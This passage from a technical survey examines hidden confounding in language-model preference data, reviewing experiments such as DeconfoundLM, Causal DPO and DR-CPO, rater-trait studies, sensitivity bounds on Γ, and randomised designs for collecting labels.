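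The guarantee requires a known number of types, detectable differences in how they behave, and long sequences. The simulated sequences had 60 steps, whereas the Llama 3 dialogues averaged 3.8 turns, so a developer would probably have to link many conversations by the same user. The theorem also assumes that the hidden trait affects what happens next but doesn't directly affect the reward. Raters' traits do affect their verdicts, so the theorem would have to be extended to cover preference data.

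## Language-model experiments with confounded feedback

The tests of robust policy learning described so far used patients, job trainees and simulated people. Several groups have also trained language models or reward models on feedback they knew was biased, in some cases because they had biased it themselves. Their experiments show how much harm the bias does and how much of that harm a correction can undo.

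### Models that learn the confounder

Loghmani tested whether a language model would learn Academia Stack Exchange's tendency to give Monday answers higher scores. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer, then used DPO to train a model to prefer the higher-scoring of two answers to the same question. The phrase does not affect an answer's quality, but the day of posting determines whether the phrase appears and also affects the score.

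Loghmani counted the word "Happy" in the answers to 3,000 new questions. A model trained only to imitate the forum's answers used it 13.7% of the time, close to the one in seven expected from the data. The model trained with DPO used it 21.2% of the time. The original model, with neither kind of training, used it 1.1% of the time.

A very small bias can produce this increase. DPO multiplied the odds of the word by 1.7. If the penalty weight β were 0.1, the best policy would show the same increase when the phrase added 0.053 to an answer's reward. Monday answers would then win only 51.3% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers.

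Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied the strength of the bias by augmenting HH-RLHF to control how closely raters' objectives matched the type of prompt. When the match was complete, accuracy on mismatched cases, such as judging a provocative prompt for helpfulness, was below 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is mainly an overlap problem, because helpfulness raters never write provocative prompts in this setting.

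In the UltraFeedback test, correlation between two response qualities lowered accuracy outside the training distribution from 64.5% to 57.8%. The two qualities usually appeared together, so it was hard to tell which one had earned the preference, and raters' traits played no part in the drop.

Loghmani's second dataset comes from the news site Upworthy, which randomly showed readers different headlines for the same story and recorded how often they clicked. One model learned from these randomised comparisons, and another learned from a simulated ordinary log, which kept one headline from each test and its click rate. Both models then predicted the better headline in new randomised tests. The first scored 0.82 and the second 0.74, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

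Confounding cannot account for the whole gap. Click rates varied from month to month regardless of the headline, but the second model was also trained on only about 26% as many headlines, and its training data never included two headlines for the same story.

A more specific sign of confounding appeared when Loghmani chose how strongly to limit the model's fit to its training data. The model scored best on held-out data from the imitation log at a setting of 18,000, but best in the randomised tests at 50,000. The held-out data had the same monthly pattern as the training data, so learning that pattern improved the model's score on them. At 50,000, the model's predictions followed the pattern less closely. A developer with only the log would have chosen 18,000 and could not have detected the mistake.

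### Subtracting a recorded confounder

Loghmani's correction, DeconfoundLM, estimates how much a recorded confounder contributes to the outcome, subtracts that contribution, and trains on what remains. The forum and Upworthy data could not test it, because nobody knows how much of the weekday or monthly pattern is confounding. Loghmani therefore simulated the outcomes of sports headlines:

outcome = sentiment + 0.1 × popularity + noise.

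Sentiment measures how positive the headline is and stands in for quality. Popularity is higher for headlines that mention East Coast teams. In one version of the simulation it has no connection with sentiment. In the other, popularity falls by 10.5 for each unit of sentiment, as might happen if sad events drew large audiences. Substituting this into the formula gives

outcome = −0.05 × sentiment + 0.1 × (team effect) + noise.

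The data then suggest that positive headlines do slightly worse, although the simulation counts sentiment as a benefit with a coefficient of 1.

The table shows the average sentiment of 3,000 generated headlines after reinforcement learning with different rewards. A model trained only to imitate existing headlines scored 0.48.

| Reward used in training | Popularity unrelated to sentiment | Popularity falls with sentiment |
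|---|---|---|
| True sentiment plus noise | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Outcome, ignoring popularity | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Outcome, with popularity written in the text | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Outcome, with popularity as a numerical input | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| DeconfoundLM | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The model that ignored popularity also learned to mention East Coast teams, which appeared in about 1,190 of its headlines in the first version, compared with 531 for DeconfoundLM. The middle rows show that recording the confounder in the log may not solve the problem. In both, the reward model had the confounder as an input, and in the harder version it still learned almost nothing about sentiment.

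DeconfoundLM succeeded because it estimated popularity's effect with an instrumental variable, which a simulation can supply but a preference log may lack.

The subtraction also depends on a causal assumption that the formula doesn't establish. If sad events cause both gloomy headlines and large audiences, popularity is a confounder and subtracting its effect is correct. But the same equations would also hold if cheerful headlines drove readers away. The loss of readers would then be an effect of the headline, and removing it would make cheerful headlines look far better than they are.

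### Averaging over recorded groups

Le and colleagues tested Causal DPO on real preference data, adjusting for the rater's task in HH-RLHF and the Reddit community in SHP. They added no artificial confounding and assumed that no other confounder existed. They trained three small models and measured how often each model's implied reward agreed with held-out labels, and how often a larger model acting as judge preferred its answers to the ones people had chosen in the dataset.

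| Dataset | Model | Accuracy: DPO | Accuracy: Causal DPO | Win rate: DPO | Win rate: Causal DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 57.4% | 58.2% | 56.5% | 56.8% |
| HH-RLHF | TinyLlama-1.1B | 58.2% | 60.2% | 54.7% | 56.8% |
| HH-RLHF | Qwen2.5-3B | 60.2% | 62.9% | 58.2% | 57.5% |
| SHP | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 58.6% | 64.5% | 52.7% | 54.5% |
| SHP | TinyLlama-1.1B | 60.6% | 63.7% | 52.8% | 55.0% |
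| SHP | Qwen2.5-3B | 58.6% | 64.5% | 55.0% | 55.5% |

Causal DPO had the higher accuracy every time and the higher win rate in five of six comparisons. In the sixth, its win rate was also below the 59.9% achieved by β-DPO, a DPO variant that adjusts the penalty weight during training.

These gains are less certain than they look. Every accuracy that Le and colleagues report is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests that they used 256 test pairs each time. If so, the margin of error on each accuracy is about 6 percentage points, and the smallest gain amounts to two pairs.

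The algorithm itself raises a bigger doubt. Causal DPO is supposed to estimate the win rate within each community and then average over communities, which requires the model to learn each community's preferences from that community's labels. But the published algorithm writes a randomly drawn community into the prompt, regardless of which community the label came from, so a vote from AskAcademia can be marked as AskAnthropology during training.

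The mark is then unrelated to the label, so a flexible model minimises its loss by predicting the same pooled win rate under every mark. In the expert example, it would learn 0.78 both for raters marked as experts and for those marked as others, so the average would also be 0.78. If the code follows the published algorithm, Causal DPO has the same confounded target as DPO, and any real gains come from something else, perhaps the variety that the marks add to the prompts. Drawing two, four or six of the 18 communities also made little difference to accuracy, as expected if the marks carried no information.

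### A reversed outcome model

Lin and colleagues published an early test in 2024. Their method, doubly robust causal preference optimization (DR-CPO), combines a randomised dataset with an outcome model, which predicts how people would rate any text and can learn from confounded data. With w the ratio of a text's probability under the new policy to its probability in the randomised dataset, the estimated value is

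average of w × (rating − predicted rating) over the randomised texts + average predicted rating of texts like the new policy's.

If every prediction is 10 points too high, the first average is 10 points too low and the second is 10 points too high, so the errors cancel. Errors that vary from text to text also cancel on average. So the estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the outcome model is, as long as the randomisation probabilities are correct.

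The test used texts about the 2019–2020 Hong Kong democracy protests, assembled from randomly chosen passages. Each participant read one text and rated from 0 to 100 how far the United States should support Hong Kong. To imitate severe confounding, Lin and colleagues negated every rating and trained the outcome model on the result. DR-CPO kept the correct ratings for its randomised part and received no information about the reversal. For each method, the team trained Llama 2 7B once with an outcome model based on the correct ratings and once with the one based on the negated ratings. GPT-4 then chose the more persuasive text in 600 pairs.

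| Method | Win rate of the clean version over the reversed one | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model only | 54.6% | 50.6% to 58.6% |
| DR-CPO | 45.6% | 41.6% to 49.6% |
| Randomised data only | 50.5% | 46.5% to 54.5% |

The last row is a control, because that method has no outcome model to reverse. As expected, the reversal hurt the method that relied on the outcome model alone. But it seemed to help DR-CPO, although in theory it should have no systematic effect on that method. Lin and colleagues leave the result for future work. The clean outcome model may have been poor, since even with clean predictions DR-CPO lost to the method that used only randomised data in 55.9% of comparisons. But if the clean predictions had pointed the wrong way, reversing them should also have helped the method that relied on the outcome model alone.

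The small differences are also hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues updated only a small part of each model, and judges barely agreed about the texts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.17 among people and 0.22 between people and GPT-4. If judges disagree that much, even a large improvement in persuasiveness may produce a win rate close to 50%.

Reversing every rating also differs from hidden confounding. Readers' traits did not affect which texts they saw, so there is no odds ratio for Γ to limit. The experiment shows that a randomised sample can protect training from a badly wrong outcome model, but not how wrong an outcome model would become if, say, supporters of the protests had chosen to read the more passionate texts. The confidence intervals cover only the sampling error in GPT-4's 600 choices.

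### Noisy and self-selected feedback

Two methods from 2026 use feedback from ordinary users' clicks, copies and votes. *CausalRM* corrects for mistakes in this feedback and for selective labelling (users choosing when to give feedback).

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, concentrate on mistakes and allow the error rate to vary from one response to another. Let q₁ be the chance that a user who likes a response leaves negative feedback, and q₀ the chance that a user who dislikes it leaves positive feedback. Then

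P(recorded like) = (1 − q₁ − q₀) × P(true like) + q₀.

If both error rates are 10%, a recorded like should count as 1.125 and a recorded dislike as −0.125. If 78% of the recorded labels are likes, the corrected share of likes is 0.78 × 1.125 − 0.22 × 0.125 = 0.85. Pan and colleagues proved that training on losses corrected this way is unbiased if the error rates are right.

Analysts generally cannot determine those rates from the noisy feedback alone. An analyst who knew only that each rate was at most 10% could conclude that between 75.6% and 86.7% of users liked the response. This is again partial identification, but it assumes a limit on mistakes rather than on confounding. Pan and colleagues instead use a few clean labels to estimate the rates. They report that their method produces more accurate reward models and better policies than earlier noise corrections.

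Their definition of a mistake is questionable for preference data. In one of their examples, they treat a practical reply as the true preference over an empathetic one, so annotators who value empathy are a source of noise. But those annotators may want something different, in which case their votes belong in the win rate. They also suggest using expert audits to get clean labels. In the worked example, experts choose the technical answer 90% of the time, so calibrating to their labels would move the estimate from 0.78 towards 0.90, further from the true 0.60.

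| Method | Bias in the feedback | What the correction relies on |
|---|---|---|
| DeconfoundLM | Popularity raises the outcome | Recorded popularity and an instrumental variable |
| Causal DPO | Task or community affects prompts and labels, and in SHP also responses | Recorded task or community |
| DR-CPO | The outcome model learns from reversed ratings | Correct ratings of randomly assigned texts |
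| CausalRM | Users make mistakes and choose when to respond | Models of the mistakes and the choice |
| CleanRM | Users make mistakes at varying rates | A few clean labels |

Each correction produces a single estimate or trained model. If the correction's assumption is wrong, the output does not indicate how large the error could be.

### Accuracy is not policy value

Most of these experiments report accuracy on held-out pairs or an AI judge's win rate, neither of which is the policy value defined at the start.

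Held-out labels have the same confounding as the rest of the log, so the reward model that predicts them best can be the wrong one. In the variant of the expert example where confounding reverses the ranking, the technical answer wins 63% of logged comparisons but only 45% in the whole population. A reward model that wrongly ranks it first matches 63% of held-out labels, while one with the correct ranking matches 37%. Higher accuracy on SHP's held-out votes therefore can't show that Causal DPO removed the influence of community. The randomised Upworthy tests don't have this weakness.

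Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the reward gap, which determines how far training moves the policy. In the original expert example, the confounded and correct rewards both rank the technical answer first, so they have the same accuracy on any set of labels. With β at 0.5, the confounded reward produces a policy that gives the technical answer 93% of the time. Estimating that policy's value against the plain answer from the log would give 0.76, but its true value is 0.59, a 17-point error that accuracy doesn't reveal.

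Win rates judged by GPT-4 or Qwen come closer to measuring the policy value because they compare whole policies on fresh responses, but they still reflect one model's choices. They could stand in for the policy value only if the judge chose each response as often as the target population does, and the low agreement in the Hong Kong study gives little reason to assume that.

### The missing experiment

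A search of preprints posted since June 2025 turned up no experiment that reports an interval for the value of a preference-trained policy while allowing for hidden confounding. The ingredients exist. An experiment could combine them as follows:

1. Recruit raters, record a trait such as expertise, and have everyone judge the same set of response pairs. Their verdicts give the true win rates for this group.
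2. Build a confounded log by keeping one label from each rater. Keep the label on the technical pair for 80% of the experts and 20% of the others, and a label on some other pair for the rest. Then delete the trait. Γ is now 4 by construction if half the raters are experts.
3. Train a policy on the log with RLHF or DPO, letting it choose only among responses that the raters judged, so that overlap holds.
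4. Use the log alone to calculate bounds on the policy's value for several values of Γ.
5. Check whether the bounds contain the value that the full set of verdicts gives. Repeat with other logs, traits and strengths of confounding.

The first step requires new data because, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out, the available RLHF datasets typically contain only prompts, responses and labels. About 2,400 raters would be enough to estimate the win rate for one pair to within 2 percentage points.

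The theorems guarantee that the bounds contain the true value if Γ is large enough and the analyst knows each pair's propensity and observed win rate exactly. The experiment would show what happens when those win rates come from a reward model and the analyst must choose Γ without seeing the trait. In the expert example, an analyst who chose a Γ of 2 would report an interval that misses the true win rate. The experiment would also show whether intervals that contain the true value are narrow enough to tell a better policy from a worse one.

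Researchers outside language modelling have run similar tests. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) hid a known confounder and measured how far the estimated bounds were from the correct ones. For one of its estimators, the error grew steadily as Γ rose, so testing at a single value of Γ could make a method look better than it is. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) simulated increasingly strong confounding. Treatment rules learned from instrumental-variable bounds stayed close to the best worst-case rule, while the agreement scores of methods that assumed no hidden confounding dropped to between 57% and 70%.

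When researchers plant confounding in an experiment, its realism depends on their choices. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) studied naturally occurring confounding by comparing estimates from observational data on a new software feature with the results of an experiment. Careful adjustment recovered the experimental result for a general measure of device performance, but no method recovered it for the performance measure that the feature targeted. A chatbot developer could run the same comparison on votes from users whose subscription determines which model they use, with a randomised group as the benchmark. If the interval missed the randomised result by more than sampling error, the developer's Γ was too small for those users or another assumption had failed.

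## How large rater effects are in collected preference data

A hidden confounder has to affect both how raters judge responses and which responses they see. Researchers have measured the first effect in many datasets but hardly measured the second. In the datasets with the most information about raters, every group often judged the same material, which removes the second effect by design. A developer choosing Γ therefore has to rely on indirect evidence.

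### How much recorded traits explain

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked for safety datasets that record both raters' demographics and where the raters come from, and found that only eight of 1,062 candidates qualified. For each dataset, they fitted a model that separates the effect of the item from the effect of the rater, meaning how strict or lenient that person is across everything they rate. They then added age, gender and, where available, ethnicity, and measured how much of the variance between raters these traits explained.

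The average was 5.25%. Cultural zones, which group countries with similar values and histories, explained 5.08% when used instead of demographics. The table shows five of the eight datasets.

| Dataset | Raters | What they judged | Variance between raters explained by demographics | Explained by cultural zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | About 1,300 | Their own chatbot conversations | 2.7% | 1.4% |
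| DICES-990 | 119 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| DIVE | 636 | Safety of generated images | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| D3 | About 4,300 | Offensiveness of text | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| CulturalFrames | 379 | Stereotypes in generated images | 4.4% (not significant) | 18.4% |

These are shares of the stable differences between raters, so the shares of all disagreement are even smaller. In the expert example, stable differences make up 34% of the variance in choices, so traits that explained 5.25% of those differences would explain 1.8% of the total. If those traits affected what raters see as strongly as expertise does, the omitted-variable-bias formula would give an error of at most 4 percentage points, compared with 18 for expertise. An error of that size could still reverse a close comparison between two models.

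This is not very reassuring, because about 95% of the stable differences between raters remain unexplained, so an unrecorded trait could have a much larger effect than age or gender. Saakyan and colleagues cite earlier findings that raters' moral values and individual habits predict safety labels better than demographics do.

Second, the model measures general strictness, which matters little when one person compares two responses, because a strict rater marks both down. Preference labels depend more on disagreements about particular responses, which can be large even if the average effect is small. For example, none of eight raters from countries with secular, self-expressive values considered an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church harmful, but all five from countries with traditional, self-expressive values did. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four such groups and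 estimated that, in most of the datasets, roughly 10% of items would seem unsafe to a majority in exactly one group. With a stricter statistical threshold, the figure fell to about 3%.

Low agreement between raters doesn't show whether their traits are the cause. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports agreement of 0.24 for DICES safety ratings and 0.27 for a set of toxicity ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Demographics predicted the safety ratings poorly, but age strongly predicted the toxicity ratings.

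A small share of variance can also include a large effect on one group. In a study of sexism labels on tweets, *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variance to differences between tweets, leaving 8% for demographics and error combined. Yet annotators from Africa had an odds ratio of only 0.06 for calling a tweet sexist, which would lower a 50% chance to about 6%.

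*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) provides the evidence closest to preference labels. It surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday chatbot prompts, drawn at random from 60, which rules out confounding, and chose among four responses to each. Three of the responses expressed different values, such as a religious, a secular and a balanced answer. Every country had a substantial number of people in each of the four combinations of traditional or secular values with survival or self-expression values, so a developer who recorded only a rater's country would miss most of that variety.

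### Beliefs about what a system can do

Some influences on judgement would not appear in any demographic profile. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's preferences depend on how capable they think a system is. They randomly assigned participants to watch a simulated self-driving car behave safely, to watch one drift across lanes and crash, or to watch neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of driving clips. In each pair, both cars drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously.

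Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the final analysis used 46 from each group. Those who had watched the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had watched the safe car did (p = 0.015). The effect size was a Cliff's delta of 0.31, which means that if we draw one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash will be the more cautious 31 percentage points more often than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

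The size of this effect is uncertain because Dandekar and colleagues analysed only answers given with extremely high confidence. The videos may have changed which answers people felt confident about, in which case the random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison. Driving clips are also very different from text, so the effect may not be the same size in text preference data.

Still, a similar belief could easily become a hidden confounder in a chatbot log. A user who has seen a model fail at programming might switch to a stronger model and also judge its code more suspiciously. The log would contain the stronger model's answers and the harsher ratings, but not the earlier failure.

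### Which raters see which responses

In the DIVE dataset, a rater's demographics are almost unrelated to which images they saw. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports dividing raters into 30 demographic groups and spreading the ratings almost evenly, so that each group judged an average of 936 of the 1,000 images. DICES-990 and D3 similarly balance each item's ratings across countries. In CulturalFrames, by contrast, raters from each culture judged a separate set of images, so no image has ratings from more than one culture.

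PRISM is more like ordinary chatbot use. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links every rating from its 1,500 participants to a detailed profile of the participant. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), participants wrote their own opening prompt and rated responses from up to four language models. The model they rated highest then wrote all the responses for the rest of the conversation, so a participant's taste determined which model's responses they judged next.

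If an analyst pooled all the turns and discarded the opening ratings, each model's later responses would be rated disproportionately by people who already liked that model. Keeping the opening ratings removes the confounding but reveals a lack of overlap, because a participant who rated one model highest could not see another model's responses later. Zhang and colleagues avoided both problems in their experiments by using only the opening turns, for which PRISM sampled responses independently from 21 models.

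PRISM's design also makes its 2.7% figure hard to interpret. Each conversation has only one rater, so a difference between two groups' ratings might come from what they asked instead of how they judged the answers.

Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators. At least ten annotators judged the same responses for 2,582 of its prompts, so their judgments can be compared directly. But annotators wrote every prompt after the first turn, so their traits could influence the rest of the conversation.

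On some questions, the responses may vary too little for much confounding. Zhang and colleagues found that four responses sampled from a model in the usual way included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. If almost nobody sees a religious answer, a rater's religion can't have much effect on whether they see one, but the labels also contain little evidence about a policy that would give religious answers. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised the share of sets that included a traditional one to 60%.

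There appears to be no published estimate of how much a commercial chatbot user's traits change the odds of seeing a particular response to the same prompt. PRISM compares conversation topics by raters' location, which shows how prompts vary with location but doesn't measure whether raters who write the same prompt see different responses.

### Benchmarking Γ on a recorded trait

Without a direct measurement, an analyst can calculate how large Γ would have to be if one of the recorded traits were missing. Kallus and Zhou did this by removing each trait in turn from the hormone therapy records. For each trait, the largest resulting change in the odds is the Γ needed to allow for its absence.

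Suppose a log records whether each rater is a subscriber, and the technical answer wins 78% of comparisons among subscribers and among everyone else.

| Raters | Sessions | Sessions with the pair | Propensity | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 400 | 260 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| Others | 600 | 240 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Without the subscription column, every rater would get a propensity of 0.50. The odds would change by a factor of 1.86 for subscribers and 1.5 for the others, so the benchmark Γ is 1.86. If no hidden trait were stronger than subscription status, the true win rate would be between 0.69 and 0.83.

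The developer then has to judge whether something unrecorded could matter more than subscription. "Twice as strong" is ambiguous. Doubling the ratio gives a Γ of 3.71 and a lower bound of 0.495, while doubling its logarithm gives a Γ of 3.45 and a lower bound of 0.511. The technical answer is guaranteed a majority only under the logarithmic definition, and both values of Γ are below the 4 that expertise required in the original example.

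Removing one trait at a time can also make every trait look weak. If the log contained both subscription and monthly usage, each could partly stand in for the other, and the propensities might barely change when only one was removed. Removing related traits together avoids this problem.

The benchmark is useful only if it comes from data in which traits could influence what people see. In DIVE, removing age or gender would leave the propensities almost unchanged and suggest a Γ close to 1. That value would be correct for DIVE but would give no information about a chatbot that uses memory or routes subscribers to a different model.

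### Booking.com and the Windows feature

Data scientists at the travel site Booking.com wanted to know whether adding an extra product, such as a taxi transfer, to an accommodation booking makes customers come back more often. Loyal customers might buy more extras and also book more often anyway, but the data did not measure loyalty directly. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team used membership variables as a benchmark because these seemed similar to loyalty.

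The original analysis covered more than 20 million trips. To protect confidential results, Bach and colleagues published numbers from a simulated version, in which the extra product appeared to cause 0.123 additional bookings per customer. A hidden trait as strong as membership would explain 11% of the remaining variation in later bookings and 0.3% of the average odds of buying an extra. Allowing for such a trait lowered the estimate to 0.084 at worst, or 0.071 once sampling error was included. The true effect in the simulation was 0.070, just below the interval.

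With the real data, the effect stayed positive under several benchmarks of intermediate strength, but the lower bound became negative when the team assumed a hidden trait as strong as all the loyalty measures combined. The data scientists and business experts considered that scenario implausible and concluded that the effect was positive. They had no experiment to check this judgement, because forcing customers to accept products would have been costly and ethically questionable.

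Microsoft did run an experiment on the software feature mentioned earlier, turning it on for a random group of Windows devices while other users chose for themselves. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* reports that for the targeted outcome, where adjustment failed, the best estimates from users' own choices showed a fall of about 54 percentage points, compared with 43 in the experiment.

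The sensitivity analysis made this wrong estimate look safer than the correct one for general performance. A hidden trait whose effects on adoption and on the outcome were moderately correlated would need to explain about 75% of the remaining variation in both to eliminate the estimated effect on the targeted outcome, but only 1.3% to eliminate the effect on the general measure. The benchmark was total device usage, the strongest recorded trait for the general measure. A hidden trait of that strength could have erased the correct estimate but would have moved the wrong one by only about one percentage point, although its actual error was 11 points.

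Part of the explanation is that the analysis tested whether confounding could reduce the effect to zero. The feature's estimated effect on the targeted outcome was so large that the estimate could be badly wrong and the true effect still far from zero. A developer might make the same mistake by reporting an estimated win rate as reliable after checking only whether it could fall below one half.

The recorded traits also barely predicted the targeted outcome, so the researchers had to use a benchmark from the other outcome. Preference data could have the same problem if the log contains only demographics. The marginal sensitivity model doesn't need a benchmark for verdicts, but its Γ still depends on what the analyst knows about exposure.

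### When hidden traits differ from recorded ones

The main objection to benchmarking is that a trait may be missing because it is unlike the recorded ones. Companies record subscriptions for billing, and survey researchers record age because it is easy to ask about. Neither has much reason to record whether a user distrusts technical language.

*Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Wang, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about minimum wages and teenage employment, comparing American counties in states that raised their minimum wage in 2007 with counties in states that did not. In 2006, before the change, employment in the first group had already fallen 3.9% relative to the second. The groups also differed considerably in population, education, poverty and region, but after adjusting for these differences, the relative fall was still 3.8%. Something the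 data didn't capture seems to have caused it.

The recorded differences were large, but they changed the estimated effect of the minimum wage by less than 1 percentage point, partly because they explained only about 1.4% of the variation in employment trends among the comparison counties. Wang and colleagues still recommend comparisons with recorded traits because they make judgements about hidden traits explicit. That seems reasonable, provided the developer treats the benchmark as a starting point, not a maximum.

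### Different limits for different users

Another objection, from research on recommender systems, is that a single Γ for all users is too crude. Li (2026), in *PUID*, argues that hidden confounding should be weaker for users and items with detailed profiles, because the recorded data leave less unexplained. Li therefore proposes a separate Γ for each user-item pair.

The proposed formula doesn't match this argument. It calculates Γ from how much the recorded features reduce uncertainty about which items a user sees, so Γ rises as the features explain more. The formula also allows Γ to fall below 1. Li justifies the calculation by assuming that hidden traits are informative in proportion to recorded ones, the assumption that critics of benchmarking reject.

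On three recommendation datasets, Li compared the main versions of the method with equivalent ones that used a single limit. Using individual limits raised the score for ranking items correctly for each user by 0.002 to 0.009, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Such small gains are weak evidence that the individual limits measure real differences in confounding.

The idea is more convincing when the limits come from knowledge of how the product works. Suppose memory is off in 80% of a chatbot's sessions, and the responses in those sessions depend only on the recorded conversation. Γ is then 1 for those sessions, and the developer allows a Γ of 4 for the other 20%. If the technical pair appears in half the sessions of each kind and the technical answer wins 78% of comparisons in both, its true win rate is between 0.72 and 0.80. A Γ of 4 for all sessions would give the earlier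 range of 0.49 to 0.86. The developer can get the narrower range by recording only whether memory was on, without recording what it contained.

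## Data collection that removes or narrows the uncertainty

Benchmarks and product knowledge can help a developer choose Γ, but they can't confirm the choice. A developer who can still collect labels can instead use random assignment to remove confounding, or another design that replaces the choice of Γ with an assumption that may be easier to defend.

### Random assignment

If chance decides which response pair each rater sees, unconfoundedness follows from the design and the developer doesn't have to assume it.

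The developer must still decide whether to randomise the prompts as well. Randomising them means that some raters will judge questions they would never ask. In the earlier example of a niche medical prompt that comes mostly from experts, the technical answer would win 60% of the time under random assignment, but the people who ask the question prefer it 78% of the time.

A chatbot developer can avoid this mismatch by letting users write their own prompts and randomising only the responses. In 1% of sessions, for example, the developer could generate both answers without using memory, subscription or past usage. Some users would get less suitable answers in those sessions. A policy that relies on memory needs a different experiment, which randomly assigns users to the new policy or the reference one.

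Estimating one win rate to within 2 percentage points takes about 2,400 randomised labels, so doing this separately for 100 topics would take 240,000. Those labels still would not measure how strongly people prefer an answer. Estimating that requires assumptions or richer feedback.

Random assignment also doesn't ensure that raters answer. If 10% of raters skip the comparison and the technical answer wins 60% of the rest, its win rate among all raters is between 54% and 64%. If voting is voluntary and only 5% of users vote, the same 60% win rate among voters gives a range of 3% to 98% among all users.

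### A small randomised sample beside a large log

A developer with a large log may be able to afford only a few hundred randomised labels. Pooling them with the logged labels would waste them. For example, pooling 400 randomised labels with a win rate of 0.60 and 10,000 logged labels with a win rate of 0.78 gives an estimate of 0.77.

Jung and Yang (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation*, combine a trial with observational data without letting confounding bias the result. For a win rate, one part of their method becomes

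estimate = average randomised label + ω × (average prediction over the log's prompts − average prediction over the randomised prompts).

The predictions come from a model trained on the confounded log, and ω sets how much to rely on them. If every prediction is 18 points too high, the error cancels inside the brackets. More generally, if both sets of prompts come from the same population, the bracketed term averages zero however wrong the model is. If they come from different populations, the developer must reweight the log's prompts, and poor weights can bring back bias.

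The log may add little precision. With a single prompt and pair, every prediction is the same, so the bracket is zero and the estimate is just the randomised average. With many prompts, the log improves precision by helping to predict which ones have high win rates. Jung and Yang show that this part of the method can remove no more variance than the variation in true effects between people with different recorded data. If win rates average 0.60 across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, that variation is a sixth of the total variance in labels. With a log of any size, 400 randomised labels would then give at most the precision of 480 without the log.

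The full method also uses the log to improve predictions within the trial, which helps most when the trial is too small to train a good model. In simulations and on two benchmarks, the method outperformed both trial-only estimation and naive pooling.

The developer can also choose where to randomise. *Observationally Informed Adaptive Causal Experimental Design* (2026) proposes spending the experimental budget on learning the observational model's bias instead of learning every outcome from scratch. *Budgeted Active Experimentation for Treatment Effect Estimation from Observational and Randomized Data* (2026) chooses which people to randomise under a fixed budget. If the assumptions behind causal correction with the observational data are doubtful, it suggests using those data only to prepare the model and basing the estimate on the randomised sample.

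### The smallest Γ that fits both samples

A randomised sample can also show that Γ must exceed some minimum. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2023) presents a test of whether a trial result lies within the bounds that an observational study gives for a chosen Γ. If it doesn't, that Γ is too small. Earlier tests checked only for the presence of confounding, so with enough data they would reject a study for a negligible amount.

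Suppose 400 randomly assigned raters judge the technical pair and 60% choose the technical answer. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400) = 0.0245, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.552 to 0.648. In the log, the pair appears in half of all sessions and the technical answer wins 78% of the time. For the values of Γ that matter here, the sharp lower bound is

1 − 0.22 × (0.5 + 0.5Γ) = 0.89 − 0.11Γ.

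This equals 0.60 when Γ is 2.64 and 0.648 when Γ is 2.20. If we ignore sampling error in the log, any Γ below 2.20 is inconsistent with the two samples. With 100 randomised raters and the same result, the minimum Γ would be 1.76, and with 10,000 it would be 2.55.

The developer doesn't need Γ for this pair, because the randomised labels estimate its win rate directly. The minimum is more useful as a warning about prompts that no randomised rater judged, but it is not a safe value of Γ for those prompts. Even an unlimited randomised sample would give a minimum of only 2.64 here, although expertise changes the odds by a factor of 4. Confounding may also be stronger on other prompts.

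The method assumes that people with the same recorded data would respond the same way, on average, in both samples. If only 20% of the randomised raters were experts, the technical answer's win rate in the randomised sample would be 0.42. Reconciling that rate with the log would require a Γ of 13, even though much of the gap would come from recruiting different people.

The test can also miss confounding because it compares averages. Suppose the log overstates the win rate by 18 points on medical prompts and understates it by 18 points on an equal number of cooking prompts. The errors cancel, so the smallest consistent Γ is 1. Testing each topic separately would reveal the problem but would require more randomised labels.

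### Instruments

If the developer cannot randomise the responses, something else that is random may influence them. An annotation service might randomly send raters to one of two queues that show different mixes of pairs. The queue is an instrument if it meets three conditions:

- It changes how often the pair appears.
- It is unrelated to raters' hidden traits.
- It affects verdicts only through the responses that raters see.

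Random assignment to queues guarantees the second condition. The third fails if, for example, one queue also has instructions to reward detail.

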